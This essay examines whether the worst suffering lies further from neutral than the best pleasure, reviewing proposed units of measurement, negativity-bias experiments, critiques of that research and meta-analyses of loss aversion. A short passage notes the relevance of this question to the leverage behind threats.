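# Is the Worst Suffering Stronger than the Best Pleasure? Evidence from Evolved Minds and What It Means for Threats

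## What is being compared, and in what units

Peak asymmetry is the claim that the worst suffering a person or animal can undergo is further from a neutral feeling than the best pleasure they can feel. People disagree about the claim, which appears in ethics, animal welfare research and speculation about minds that do not yet exist. In everyday terms, the question is whether you would accept five minutes of your worst suffering in return for five minutes of your best pleasure.

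Brian Tomasik, who writes the site Reducing Suffering, suggests that for most people no single emotional event would be worth an equal number of minutes of torture. This is a guess, not a survey result, though it is hard to dispute. *The Planet of You*, a thought experiment posted online, puts a number on a similar trade. You can die immediately and painlessly, or go to an isolated planet as ten copies of yourself who live for fifty years. Some number S of the copies will feel the worst suffering you have ever experienced, and the rest will feel the best happiness. Your answer is the largest S you would accept.

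Suppose a person counts every copy equally, treats not existing as zero and is indifferent when S of the ten copies suffer. Then S times the worst must equal (10 − S) times the best in size, so the worst is (10 − S)/S times as far from neutral as the best. If S is five, the two are equally far from neutral, and if S is two, the worst is four times as far. If someone refuses to go even when S is one, either their ratio is above nine or they don't reason this way. They may think that nine happy copies cannot make up for one in agony, however strong the happiness is.

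### Four claims that people run together

As that last possibility shows, a refusal is hard to interpret because at least four different beliefs could lie behind it or get mixed up with it.

Negativity bias is the claim that a bad event has more psychological effect than a good event of equal size. For example, a rude remark at breakfast lowers someone's mood more than an equally kind remark would raise it. A creature could react this way to everyday remarks even if its greatest joy were as strong as its greatest pain.

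Peak asymmetry concerns only the worst and best experiences. Someone whose worst hour was spent with a kidney stone and whose best was spent at a wedding might judge that the worst hour was much further from an ordinary hour than the best one was.

Hedonic balance is the total pleasure in a life or a population minus the total suffering. A man with a dull toothache for most of the year may have a negative balance without ever suffering badly.

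The last claim is that suffering has more moral weight than equally intense pleasure. A nurse might have time either to ease one patient's headache or to give another patient, who is already comfortable, a pleasure as intense as the headache. The nurse could grant that the two feelings are equally intense and still treat the headache first, because suffering matters more morally. Tomasik holds a view of this kind. He thinks severe pains tend to be more intense than pleasures in evolved animals, but that preventing suffering would still take priority in a mind whose pleasures were just as strong. Magnus Vinding makes the same distinction in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, arguing that equal intensity would not by itself establish equal moral importance.

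Peaks and totals are the easiest pair to confuse. A woman whose feelings can range from −100 to +20 might, in one year, spend 2 hours at −100 with a kidney stone, 200 hours at −3, bored or slightly unwell, 1,000 hours at +2, 10 hours at +20, and the remaining time at zero. Multiplying intensity by hours gives 800 for her suffering and 2,200 for her pleasure, so her year totals +1,400 even though her worst feeling is five times as far from neutral as her best. Her neighbour has a symmetrical range, from −20 to +20, but spends 3,000 hours with backache at −1 and only 50 hours at +20, for a total of −2,000.

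Evidence about total happiness and unhappiness doesn't show whether people's worst moments are more intense than their best. In *Happiness Surveys* (1996), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng surveyed 41 graduate students in Beijing, who estimated on average that their happiness over the past year had been about 1.7 times their unhappiness. Any of them could still have had a worst moment far more intense than their best.

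### Valence, the neutral point and the range of a mind

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. It has a direction and an intensity. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the welfare of different animals, treats the value of an experience as its intensity multiplied by its duration. The offer of five minutes for five minutes keeps duration equal, so only intensity can differ. Ng's questionnaire asked students to picture this as a graph, with a curve of feeling that rises above and falls below a horizontal line of neutrality. Total happiness is the area above the line, and total unhappiness is the area below it. Peak asymmetry is a difference between how far the curve could rise above the line and how far it could fall below it.

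The comparison therefore depends on where the line between positive and negative is. Ng found this easy enough to judge from experience: his welfare was positive when he enjoyed poetry or good food, negative when he was very sick, and close to zero most of the time. Tomasik's example of a very simple learning agent shows how such a judgment can go wrong. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1. If neutral is 0.5, a reward of 0.3 is a small pain that a reward of 0.7 exactly offsets. If neutral is 1, the agent's whole existence is suffering. If neutral is 0.9, its worst state is nine times as far from neutral as its best. The agent behaves identically in every case, so for a mind this simple, peak asymmetry may only reflect where we choose to put zero.

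The neutral point is easier to find in humans, since most people can recognise a moment that feels neither good nor bad. But people confuse it with two other ideas. One is the level below which a life is not worth having. In the discussion of *Can we trust wellbeing surveys*, a reader who had suffered constantly for years from a chronic illness objected to treating the two as the same. The objection seems right, because a person can feel bad and still prefer to exist. The other is the Epicurean idea, which Vinding takes seriously, that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If that is correct, nothing lies above neutral, and peak asymmetry is true for a reason that has little to do with how bad agony is.

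The phrase "worst suffering" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities distinguishes three ranges between a creature's best and worst experiences. The *realized* range covers the experiences it actually has, the *possible* range covers those it could have, and the *characteristic* range covers those common for its species. These ranges can differ greatly. In the organisation's invented example, pigs and chickens could both reach −100 and +100, but pigs commonly range between −90 and +90 and chickens only between −10 and +10. If moving an animal one point beyond its characteristic range costs ten times as much as moving it one point within that range, then someone deciding which animals to help should care more about the characteristic range than the possible one.

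Peak asymmetry is a claim about the range of possible experiences, but nearly everything people can report comes from experiences they have actually had. Few people have undergone torture or come near the greatest bliss a human brain could support, and Vinding points out that it is unclear which extreme most of us have come closer to. The width of a range also does not show whether it is asymmetric, because a range 200 units wide could run from −100 to +100 or from −180 to +20.

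### Candidate units

The numbers above were invented. Real ones would need a unit, and what that unit must let us compare depends on the claim. Knutsson (2016) explains that adding up happiness and suffering across individuals requires a single scale on which, for example, Ann's suffering is −2 and the happiness of Ben, Chloe and Diana is +1 each, for a total of +1. Peak asymmetry within one person requires only that we can compare how far Ann's suffering goes below zero with how far her pleasure goes above it, but no existing method lets us do this.

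The oldest proposal measures pleasure in just-perceivable increments, the smallest differences a person can feel. Francis Ysidro Edgeworth used this unit in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), where he took it as an axiom that pleasures are measurable and that one person's can be equated with another's. If one pleasure is n times as many increments above zero as another, it is worth as much as the lesser pleasure enjoyed by n times as many people, or for n times as long.

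Ng made this practical by defining a "util" as the smallest noticeable step in well-being, lasting for the shortest interval the person can notice. For example, a drinker who likes sugar in coffee may not notice the difference between 1.7 and 1.8 spoons, and the smallest increase that does make the coffee nicer marks one step. In Ng's worked example, a cup of coffee lasts 50 seconds, the shortest noticeable interval is half a second and the average enjoyment is two steps above neutral, so the cup yields 100 intervals × 2 steps = 200 utils. The Beijing students rated a serving of something they moderately liked at 413 utils on average, with a standard deviation of 514. A spread larger than the average suggests either that their enjoyment differed enormously or, more likely, that many were guessing.

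Nobody has counted how many increments of displeasure lead to agony. Knutsson asks how many a burning man perceives, and it is difficult to imagine an experiment that could answer this. A deeper objection is that if Adam perceives twice as many increments of displeasure as Bob, Adam may just be better at telling feelings apart. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a philosopher who defends a refined version of the unit, replies that sensibility is what matters, and that those who feel more should count for more. But the problem also arises within one person. Severe pain crowds out attention, so someone might distinguish fewer levels of feeling when in agony than when comparing desserts, and the count would then understate the agony.

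Edgeworth's work shows how much a unit can leave to assumption. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reconstructs his formula as π = k(f(y) − f(β)), where π is a being's pleasure, y is the stimulus it receives, β is the threshold at which pleasure begins and k is the being's "capacity for pleasure". Edgeworth set k by a being's supposed place in the order of evolution, so a famous gorilla, Mr. Pongo, counted for less than a human. He then extended the reasoning to human classes and sexes. He did not derive these rankings by counting increments, and in 1879 he conceded that some applications rested on supposed differences of capacity.

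Ratings are far easier to collect. *A Happy Probability* (2024), a working paper from Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, notes that it is odd for the scale to stop at 10 when happiness has no obvious upper limit. Ratings can be treated as true quantities only if a step from 6 to 7 represents the same change as a step from 2 to 3, and if people use the numbers in the same way. *The comparability of subjective scales* adds the more basic condition that the feeling itself comes in units, and also requires the ends of the scale to represent real limits.

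That requirement about the ends is a problem for measuring peak asymmetry even when people meet it. Suppose a questionnaire runs from −10, the worst possible feeling, to +10, the best possible. Both ends are ten points from zero because the designer put them there, so a respondent who uses the scale perfectly will report symmetry whether or not the two feelings are equally intense.

Choices avoid this, since a person who trades one experience for another has to weigh them against each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* gives the example of accepting one day of torture for ten extra happy years. Taken at face value, this choice implies that the day of torture is at most about 3,650 times as bad as a happy day is good. Gambles also allow such comparisons. Ng proposes starting from a difference already known in utils, say 50 between a better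 and a worse ice cream. If someone would run at most a 1 in 1,000 risk of some dreadful outcome to get the better ice cream, that outcome is 50 ÷ 0.001 = 50,000 utils worse than the better ice cream. The method could in principle measure even torture, provided people weigh small risks consistently. Experiments have repeatedly found that they do not, although Ng attributes most of the apparent violations to effects such as regret and the thrill of gambling.

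It is harder to decide whose choice should count. As the Center on Long-Term Risk observes, a person may judge one way at home in front of a computer and another way under torture. Someone in enough pain would give up all future pleasure to make it stop, and Tomasik allows that someone in enough bliss might accept endless suffering to prolong it. Survivors have experienced the suffering but may forget how bad it was. Tomasik concludes that no impartial standpoint exists and sides with the person in agony, but this is a moral decision and cannot serve as a measurement. Choices can also fail to reflect feelings at all, as in addiction.

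Brain activity might offer a way to compare pleasure and pain without relying on testimony. In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain* (2024), Lee, Lee and colleagues scanned 58 people while delivering either capsaicin, the burning substance in chillies, or liquid chocolate into their mouths. The participants rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt throughout. Activity in seven brain regions helped to predict the ratings of both, and the researchers trained one model to predict how intense a feeling was, whether pleasant or unpleasant. In a new group of 62 people, its predictions correlated only weakly with the ratings, at 0.16 on average.

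Participants had rated the capsaicin as more unpleasant than the chocolate was pleasant, so the researchers first matched the two sets of ratings and converted them to ranks from ±1 to ±10. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the difference that a test of peak asymmetry would look for. It illustrates Knutsson's general point that a "hedonometer" that measures feelings from brain activity must first be calibrated, and whoever calibrates it must already have decided which pain equals which pleasure.

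### The view that there is no common scale

Knutsson goes further and doubts that there is anything to calibrate. One pain might be twice as intense as another, and one pleasure twice as intense as another, without any pleasure being twice as intense as a pain. Knutsson compares this to other good and bad things in a life, where it hardly makes sense to say that the extent to which someone has close friends is five times the extent to which someone is deceiving them. On this view, someone who says "this pain is more intense than that pleasure" is saying that the pain is worse than the pleasure is good, and isn't reporting a separate psychological fact. Peak asymmetry would then be the same as the claim about value that it was supposed to be distinct from.

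Many economists share the doubt about measurement, at least for comparisons between people. One of Ng's students wrote that happiness and pain were "two separate things, not summable", although 27 of the 41 students said that Ng's definition of net happiness matched their own exactly. The students answered after about an hour of explanation from Ng, who admits that it could have influenced them.

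Derek Parfit, whom Knutsson quotes, takes a middle position. He holds that a pleasure is greater than a pain if we have reason to choose having both over having neither, as when a sublime view from a summit is worth the bitter cold. This gives the comparison a meaning, but Parfit says that the meaning is normative and that such comparisons are very imprecise.

The sceptical view probably rules out too much. Hardly anyone hesitates to say that a pinprick is smaller than joy at the birth of a child, and it is strange to call this only a judgement of value. Rough comparisons across the neutral point seem to make sense even though nobody has a unit for them. If so, good evidence can make it reasonable to believe that the worst suffering is much further from neutral than the best pleasure, though no current method can support a figure such as "40 times further".

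Even a rough answer matters for threats. An agent has leverage when it can do something its target considers very harmful with little sacrifice of its own. An agent that wants leverage would therefore threaten the worst thing it can easily do, rather than typical suffering. The further that worst thing lies below neutral, the more the agent could demand for not doing it.

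## Experiments and reviews on whether bad events affect people more than good ones

Psychologists have tested negativity bias far more often than peak asymmetry. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (*Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, 2001) reviewed evidence on everyday moods, marriage, learning, first impressions, brain activity, criticism and praise, child development and health. They concluded that bad outweighs good almost everywhere. They had hoped to find exceptions, which would have made for a more interesting theory, but found no area where good was consistently stronger.

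They use "strength" to mean causal impact. A bad thing is stronger than a good one if its effects are larger, more consistent, more varied or longer lasting. So an insult can be stronger than a compliment even if hearing it feels no more intense.

Baumeister and colleagues wrote to a mailing list of social psychologists and started from about 100 replies, without searching the literature systematically. They looked for agreement across many fields rather than the best evidence in each. Their review therefore has no overall estimate of how much stronger bad is than good, and the studies in it vary a lot in quality. Three of them show how differently researchers have made the comparison.

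In 1973, Costantini and Hoving gave children tasks that required patience, such as walking along a board as slowly as possible. Some children began with an empty container and won marbles for doing well, while others began with a full one and lost marbles for doing badly. The same number of marbles was at stake for each child, but the children who stood to lose them held back for longer.

Esses and Zanna (1995) used autobiographical stories to put people in a good, neutral or bad mood, then measured their stereotypes of other ethnic groups. In the first experiment, average self-reported mood was 1.79 in the good condition, 0.69 in the neutral one and −0.49 in the bad one. The good and bad moods were about equally far from neutral (1.10 and 1.18 points), but only the bad mood changed people's stereotypes.

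In the third study, Wills, Weiss and Patterson (1974) asked married people to report their spouse's behaviour and their own satisfaction every day for two weeks. Unpleasant behaviour accounted for 65% of the variation in satisfaction that the researchers could explain, and pleasant behaviour for 25%, although pleasant acts were about three times as common.

Wills and his co-authors did not match pleasant acts with unpleasant ones, so a spouse might have counted a cup of tea as one pleasant act and a screaming row as one unpleasant act. Costantini and Hoving avoided this problem by using marbles for both gains and losses, but losing a marble may feel worse than winning one feels good. If so, the children who could lose marbles were responding to a stronger feeling. Only Esses and Zanna's mood study, which matched feelings, comes close to holding intensity constant. If its result is right,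 a bad feeling can have more effect than a good one that is equally far from neutral.

Baumeister and colleagues describe a famous comparison in which people who had won a lottery about a year earlier were no happier than a control group, while people paralysed in an accident were less happy. They concede that nobody can establish objectively that the two events are the same size, and they put more trust in studies that use equal sums of money.

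### Four forms of the bias

In the same year, Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, divided the bias into four forms.

They call the first *negative potency*, meaning that a bad event has more effect than an objectively equal and opposite good one. In American presidential elections, for example, the governing party loses votes after a short-term economic downturn but gains none after an upturn. Loss aversion is the best-known case.

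Another form is a *steeper gradient*: as the events approach, a bad one gets worse faster than a good one gets better. The psychologist J. S. Brown measured how hard rats pulled towards food at the end of an alley, or away from a place where they had been shocked. The pull away from the shock site rose more steeply as the rats got nearer. Neal Miller suggested that this happens because a rat carries its hunger everywhere, while its fear depends on how close it is to the shock site.

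*Negativity dominance* means that a combination of good and bad events is worse than the sum of its parts. For example, someone might find losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good, yet be unhappy when both happen. Rozin and Royzman's favourite example is that a cockroach can ruin a delicious meal by touching it, but no food is delicious enough to make a plate of cockroaches edible by touching them.

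Finally, *negative differentiation* means that people draw finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones. James Averill compiled 558 English words for emotions and had people rate them, and they rated 62% as negative.

These forms need different evidence. Potency requires an objective measure, such as dollars or degrees of temperature, so Rozin and Royzman think researchers can demonstrate it in only a few areas. Dominance requires only the person's own ratings of the good and bad parts. Rozin and Royzman consider it the most robust form, but it doesn't show how strong either feeling can get, because researchers first adjust for any difference in size.

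### What later studies found

In the most ambitious later test, Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir showed news videos to 1,156 people in 17 countries and measured their skin conductance, which rises with arousal. On average, it rose more during negative stories. However, *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir* (Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effect was statistically significant in only nine of the countries. Individuals also varied so much that the original researchers thought there was a large audience for positive news, according to *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*, from the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research.

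Dubèl and colleagues repeated the skin test in the Netherlands, registering their predictions before they analysed the data. Their 97 participants watched four of the original videos: two negative ones, about a fire that destroyed a town in Peru and food shortages in Niger, and two positive ones, about zoo gorillas being released and an 11-year-old who makes stop-motion films. Skin conductance was again higher during the negative videos, but the effect was less than half as large as in the original study (0.019 against 0.042 in standardised units) and could easily have been due to chance. The result was also statistically compatible with the original one, so there may be a small effect or none.

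Participants rated the positive news videos as more arousing, at 6.45 on a nine-point scale against 4.76 for the negative ones. On another nine-point scale, from very positive to very negative, they placed the two kinds about equally far from the midpoint, with the negative videos averaging 2.55 points away and the positive ones 2.34. They may have sweated slightly more at the negative videos, but the correlation between how aroused they said they were and how much their skin conductance rose was only 0.03. Which kind of news counts as "stronger" therefore depends on the measure used.

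The evidence from judgement tasks looks firmer at first. In *Dwelling on the bad*, Burns, Pothos and White (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which 299 people read one argument for changing some behaviour and one against it, then rated how likely an average American was to make the change. Their final ratings shifted towards the argument they had read first, and shifted further when that argument was negative.

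Burns and colleagues checked whether the negative arguments were more convincing by comparing the average rating after one argument with the average after both. Each argument came first as often as it came second, so they reasoned that stronger negative arguments would lower both averages equally. But the average after both arguments was lower than the average after one, by 0.59 points in trials where people had also rated the first argument and by 1.00 point in trials where they had rated only the pair.

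This check works if people average the arguments, but it fails if they add them up. Suppose everyone starts at +2, the negative argument moves them down by 4 and the positive one moves them up by 3. After one argument, half are at −2 and half are at +5, which averages +1.5. After both, everyone is at +1. The average has fallen even though neither argument gained weight from being combined with the other. When people read four arguments in a row, their average rating fell by about 0.41 points with each one, and adding would also produce a steady fall like this. The experiments show that negative arguments had more influence, but they don't rule out that those arguments were just stronger.

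Research on learning, however, often suggests that good news affects people more than bad news. In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and learn from experience which pays more often. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026), in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, had 204 people do this while computerised informants, some of which sometimes lied, told them whether they had won. When the informant was always truthful, good news shifted people's later choices more than bad news did (estimated weights of 1.83 and 1.25). When the informant was unreliable, people still learned from good news but hardly at all from bad news. *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life* (Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023) discusses a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in a study where university students were more likely to revise their expectations about grades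 after doing better than expected than after doing worse.

These results depend partly on the models that researchers fit to people's choices. In *Bias or Optimality?*, Godara (2025) simulated an unbiased learner that updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. It gives wins and losses the same weight, but that weight shrinks as evidence accumulates, from a third to a quarter to a fifth and so on, so the learner switches machines less and less and settles on one. The standard model keeps the weight constant, but it can reproduce this settled behaviour if losses get less weight than wins. When Godara fitted the standard model to the unbiased learner's choices, the learner appeared to have a positivity bias.

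Vidal-Perez and colleagues ran a similar check on their own task and found that ideal learners would have appeared to have a negativity bias, so Godara's explanation probably doesn't account for their result. They also found that a habit of repeating earlier choices, whatever the outcome, can look like a positivity bias, but this habit could not fully explain why the relative bias was larger with unreliable informants.

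Studies also differ in what they count as bad. In the slot-machine task, the bad outcome is only the absence of a win, which is disappointing but hardly painful. The older studies in Baumeister and colleagues' review often punished children's mistakes with a loud noise and rewarded correct answers with a token or sweet. The children learned faster from the noise, but nobody knows how large a reward would match it in strength. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, a 2023 paper, unsurprisingly reports no consensus on whether people learn more from good or bad outcomes. Burns and colleagues suggest that personal relevance may explain some of the conflict, since people seem to discount bad news about themselves, such as evidence that they are less attractive than they thought.

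### Corns's critique and Baumeister's reply

The philosopher Jennifer Corns argues in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (2018) that the general claim that bad is stronger than good is too vague for any experiment to confirm or refute.

Her argument begins with the word "strength". Baumeister and colleagues treat something as strong if people remember it, think about it for a long time, agree about it, have many techniques for avoiding it or divorce because of it. These measures can give different results. Someone whose only technique for dealing with spiders is to get away from them may still find them very distressing, so their fear would be weak if measured by the number of techniques and strong if measured by distress.

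The claim that bad things affect people more than good ones has to be about things of the same magnitude, since nobody believes that every bad thing outweighs every good thing. But if researchers treat almost any large effect as a sign of strength, they could just as well treat it as a sign that the event was larger to begin with. Corns quotes Guido Peeters and Janusz Czapinski, who pointed out that if a negative stimulus has more impact because it is more intense, the result is only "a trivial intensity effect".

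In one experiment from the 2001 review, Frank Baeyens and colleagues paired new flavours with either sugar or a nasty-tasting chemical. People came to dislike the flavours paired with the chemical but did not come to like those paired with sugar. Corns notes that the participants said the sugary mixture tasted unpleasant too, so the result is not clear evidence that bad is stronger than good.

Corns's most damaging point is that opposite results both count in the theory's favour. Baumeister and colleagues cite evidence that people process bad information more slowly and thoroughly as a sign of its power, but elsewhere they cite evidence that people process it faster as a sign of its power too. They also take better memory for bad events as evidence that bad is strong. When people remember good events better, Baumeister and colleagues suggest that bad memories must be powerful if the mind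 works so hard to suppress them.

Corns also suggests that bad events may have more effect because they are surprising or informative, rather than because they are bad. People expect a hug from their partner but not an insult, so the insult may affect them more because it is surprising. You may also learn more about someone from finding out that they are a liar than from finding out that they are kind. If informativeness explains the difference, a very informative good trait, such as brilliance, should outweigh an uninformative bad one, such as clumsiness.

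Two years later, Farsides (2020) put some of these objections to Baumeister in an interview, *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*. Farsides asked how anyone could know that couples need several good moments for each bad one because of a negativity bias, and not because a fight is a bigger event than the good moments are. For example, no one expects a few cups of tea to make up for an affair.

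Baumeister agreed that the comparison requires equal magnitudes, but said that many laboratory studies had achieved this. He mentioned the marbles, equal sums of money, and an experiment in which some teachers received a bonus in advance and had to return it if their students did badly, while others received the same bonus afterwards if their students did well. On definitions, he replied that "good" and "bad" are too basic to define in simpler terms, and that people classify most things as one or the other in under half a second. He added that if the findings were due to chance, good should have come out stronger as often as bad.

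The last argument works only if researchers are equally likely to notice, publish and remember results in either direction, which is doubtful for a review that began with an appeal for examples. His point about marbles and bonuses is better because it answers the charge that nobody has made a fair comparison. Corns's complaint about shifting definitions also has little force against a single experiment that measures one thing. Corns accepts that narrower claims may turn out to be true, such as the claim that unpleasant feelings take up more attention than equally strong pleasant ones. But equal numbers of marbles don't guarantee equally strong feelings, so Baumeister's best examples don't solve the problem of intensity.

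Even if bad events are individually stronger than good ones, they may not dominate a life. Corns describes the "moderate optimism" of the philosopher Olivier Massin, who accepts the negativity bias but argues that in many areas there is more good than bad. Baumeister and colleagues likewise say that good events can outweigh bad ones by being more numerous. In the diary study of married couples, pleasant acts outnumbered unpleasant ones three to one, so if each unpleasant act counted double, the pleasant ones would still outweigh them three to two. These arguments concern hedonic balance and don't settle whether there is a peak asymmetry.

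### From mild events to extremes

These experiments involve marbles, adverts, news videos and moods rated about one point from neutral. No participant experiences anything close to the worst suffering or the best pleasure, and ethics committees would not allow an experiment that caused the worst suffering.

Better matching would not solve this. Tiffany Ito, John Cacioppo and Peter Lang, whose work Baumeister and colleagues cite, found larger brain responses to unpleasant pictures than to pleasant ones after matching the two sets for how extreme and how arousing they were. Matching is the right way to test for negativity bias, but it requires researchers to leave out any unpleasant picture too extreme for a pleasant one to match, and such pictures would be evidence of peak asymmetry.

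If the matching failed and the bad events were more intense, the finding would be a difference in intensity, not a bias. This would be closer to peak asymmetry, but only for the events the researchers chose. Losing a marble might feel worse than winning one feels good, but that would not be evidence about how torture compares with ecstasy.

Rozin and Royzman also mention evidence, from studies of how people form impressions of others, that bad outweighs good only when both are strong. But even if bad feelings grow faster than good ones, they don't necessarily end up further from neutral, because that also depends on where each stops growing. Suppose that suffering rises by two units with each step in some stimulus and pleasure by one. If suffering reaches its limit after 10 steps and pleasure after 20, both end 20 units from neutral. Brown's experiment with rats gives some evidence about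 the slopes, at least for food and shock, but none about the limits.

Of the evidence in this literature, research on trauma comes closest to the extremes. Baumeister and colleagues point out that a single episode of violence or sexual abuse can harm someone for years, and that psychologists know of no single good event with comparably lasting benefits. Corns suggests that epiphanies and revelations might qualify, and that psychologists may have overlooked them because they mostly study what goes wrong. Even so, the contrast slightly favours peak asymmetry if more intense experiences tend to have longer-lasting effects. But how long an event affects someone is a poor guide to how intense it felt, since a dislocated shoulder can be agonising but have little lasting effect, and a quiet phone call about a death can change the rest of someone's life.

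## Choices and feelings about losing and gaining money

Losing $10 and gaining $10 are the same size in dollars, so economists can measure negativity bias for money. Their measure is λ, the weight a person gives to a loss divided by the weight they give to an equal gain.

It comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually what they have now, and not by how rich it will leave them. In a common version, the value v of gaining or losing an amount x is:

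v(x) = x^ρ for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^ρ for a loss (x < 0)

If ρ is below 1, each extra dollar won or lost matters a little less than the one before. λ multiplies only the value of losses, so someone with a λ of 2 finds losing any sum twice as bad as gaining it is good. Someone with a λ below 1 is loss tolerant, meaning they care more about gaining a sum than about losing it.

If ρ is 1, value is proportional to money, and a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $12 on tails is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × λ × 12, or 5 − 6λ. Refusing it is worth zero, so a person should accept only if their λ is below 5/6, or about 0.83. Someone who weighs gains and losses equally (λ = 1) should refuse, because the toss loses a dollar on average. Someone with a λ of 2.25 would want a prize of more than $27 before risking the $12. A realistic curve makes little difference for sums this small. If ρ is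 0.88, the threshold rises only to 0.85.

### How large λ is

The most quoted value of λ is 2.25, and many economists still use it in their models. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that it is the median for 25 graduate students whom Tversky and Kahneman questioned for a 1992 paper, with no real money at stake. To get a better figure, they gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. In the published version (2024), they put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value is between 1.820 and 2.102.

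These estimates differ partly because of how researchers average them. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, give the example of one person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and another who weighs gains twice as heavily as losses (λ = 0.5). Their mean λ is 1.25, even though the two cancel out. A few very loss-averse people can also raise the mean a lot. In 85 cases where Brown and colleagues had both the mean and the median λ of the same participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Unpublished papers also gave values about 0.27 lower than published ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

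Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, estimated λ at only 1.31. They fitted the same model to raw data from experiments with gambles that mixed gains and losses, instead of using other researchers' estimates. This produced 19 estimates from 17 articles, of which only six showed statistically significant loss aversion. Brown and colleagues cover far more studies, but their results depend on how each team chose to calculate λ. I expect a common method to be fairer, though neither approach can correct for who took part in the original experiments or which gambles they saw.

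In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered the $10/$12 coin toss to a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, who received points they could exchange for money or gift cards. 60% accepted it, compared with only 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Before seeing the results, 87 experts had predicted on average that 31% of the students and 30% of the general public would accept. Their prediction for the public was half the actual rate. Only 10% of the experts said they would take the gamble themselves.

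A single choice isn't enough to separate λ from the curvature of the value function, so Chapman and colleagues also asked each person 20 questions, with a computer choosing each question based on earlier answers. By this measure, 57% of the public were loss tolerant, and two shorter versions of the test gave 47% and 55%. A third of the main sample had a λ below 0.57. Nearly 40% accepted at least one gamble in which they could lose more than twice what they could win.

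When the choice was between a sure $5.90 and an even chance of $15 or nothing, worth $7.50 on average, only 39% of the public took the gamble, compared with 49% of the students. So the public don't simply like gambling. They seem to be more cautious than students when they can only win, but less cautious when they can lose.

Carelessness is a more serious worry, because someone who clicks at random will accept half of all bad bets. The third of participants who scored lowest on a short reasoning test accepted 74% of the mixed gambles that favoured them and 60% of those that did not, while the highest-scoring third accepted 65% and 35%. The low scorers distinguished less between good and bad bets, as careless people would. But Chapman and colleagues found much the same result after removing the participants least likely to be paying attention, and 71% of the people they classed as loss tolerant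 in an earlier survey were loss tolerant again about six months later. Loss-tolerant people also gambled more in their own lives and kept a larger share of their savings in stocks. Noise therefore probably explains some of the loss tolerance, but not most of it.

This result is hard to reconcile with Brown and colleagues' finding that studies of the general population tend to report higher values of λ than studies of students. The choice of gambles may explain the discrepancy. One well-known population survey gave people 56 lotteries and estimated a median λ of 2.38, but none of the lotteries had a negative expected value, so participants could not show that they were strongly loss tolerant.

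The pattern is different again among people who run businesses. *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* (January 2026) reports on interviews with owners and managers in an industry where losses can threaten a firm's survival. Of those interviewed, 74% had a λ above 1 and 30% had one above 3, and loss aversion increased with experience of the market. Chapman and colleagues had suggested that people who suffer repeated losses might get used to them. Both could be true if it is easier to get used to losing on scratch cards than to the prospect of your business closing.

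### How the amounts on offer change the answer

The same person can look loss averse or loss tolerant depending on which other gambles they see. Rakow, Cheung and Restelli (2020), in *Losing my loss aversion*, asked people to accept or reject 64 coin-toss gambles. For some participants, the possible gains ran from 24 to 80 and the possible losses from 12 to 40. For others, the ranges were swapped. In the first session, the median λ was 1.36 when gains had the wider range and 0.85 when losses did. Every participant saw a few gambles with equal gains and losses, such as winning or losing 32. People accepted these 30% of the time when gains had the wider range and 66% when losses did.

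One explanation is a theory called decision by sampling, in which people judge an amount by how it ranks among others they have recently come across. When gains run from 24 to 80 in steps of 8, a gain of 32 is the second smallest of the eight. When losses run from 12 to 40 in steps of 4, a loss of 32 is the third largest. A bet to win or lose 32 therefore looks like a small prize against a big loss. If the ranges are swapped, the same bet looks like a big prize against a small loss.

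This creates a risk of circularity. Researchers who expect λ to be about 2 often offer gains about twice as large as the losses, so that the choices will be difficult. Rakow and colleagues mention a brain-imaging study in which the researchers chose the amounts for this reason and found a median λ of 1.93. With different amounts, they would probably have found a different value.

It is less clear that the range changes how much losses weigh. André and de Langhe reanalysed the original experiments on range, comparing only the gambles that all groups had seen, and found that λ did not differ between groups. In their reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, Walasek and Stewart agree but note that the groups still differed greatly in how often they accepted those gambles.

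The two findings are compatible because people can turn down a fair bet without giving losses any extra weight. Imagine someone who can't be bothered to gamble unless the prize exceeds the possible loss by at least $5. They refuse to toss a coin to win or lose $32, even though they treat a dollar lost and a dollar won as equal. Walasek and Stewart argue that simple accept-or-reject choices can't reliably distinguish this person from one who is loss averse. When they randomly split the data from a large experiment into two halves, a person's rank for λ in one half barely predicted their rank in the other. Their conclusion that it is futile to estimate λ from such choices seems too strong, since Chapman and colleagues' tailored questions gave estimates that correlated at 0.38 over six months. That correlation is still low for something that economists often treat as a basic feature of a person.

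### The dispute over stake size

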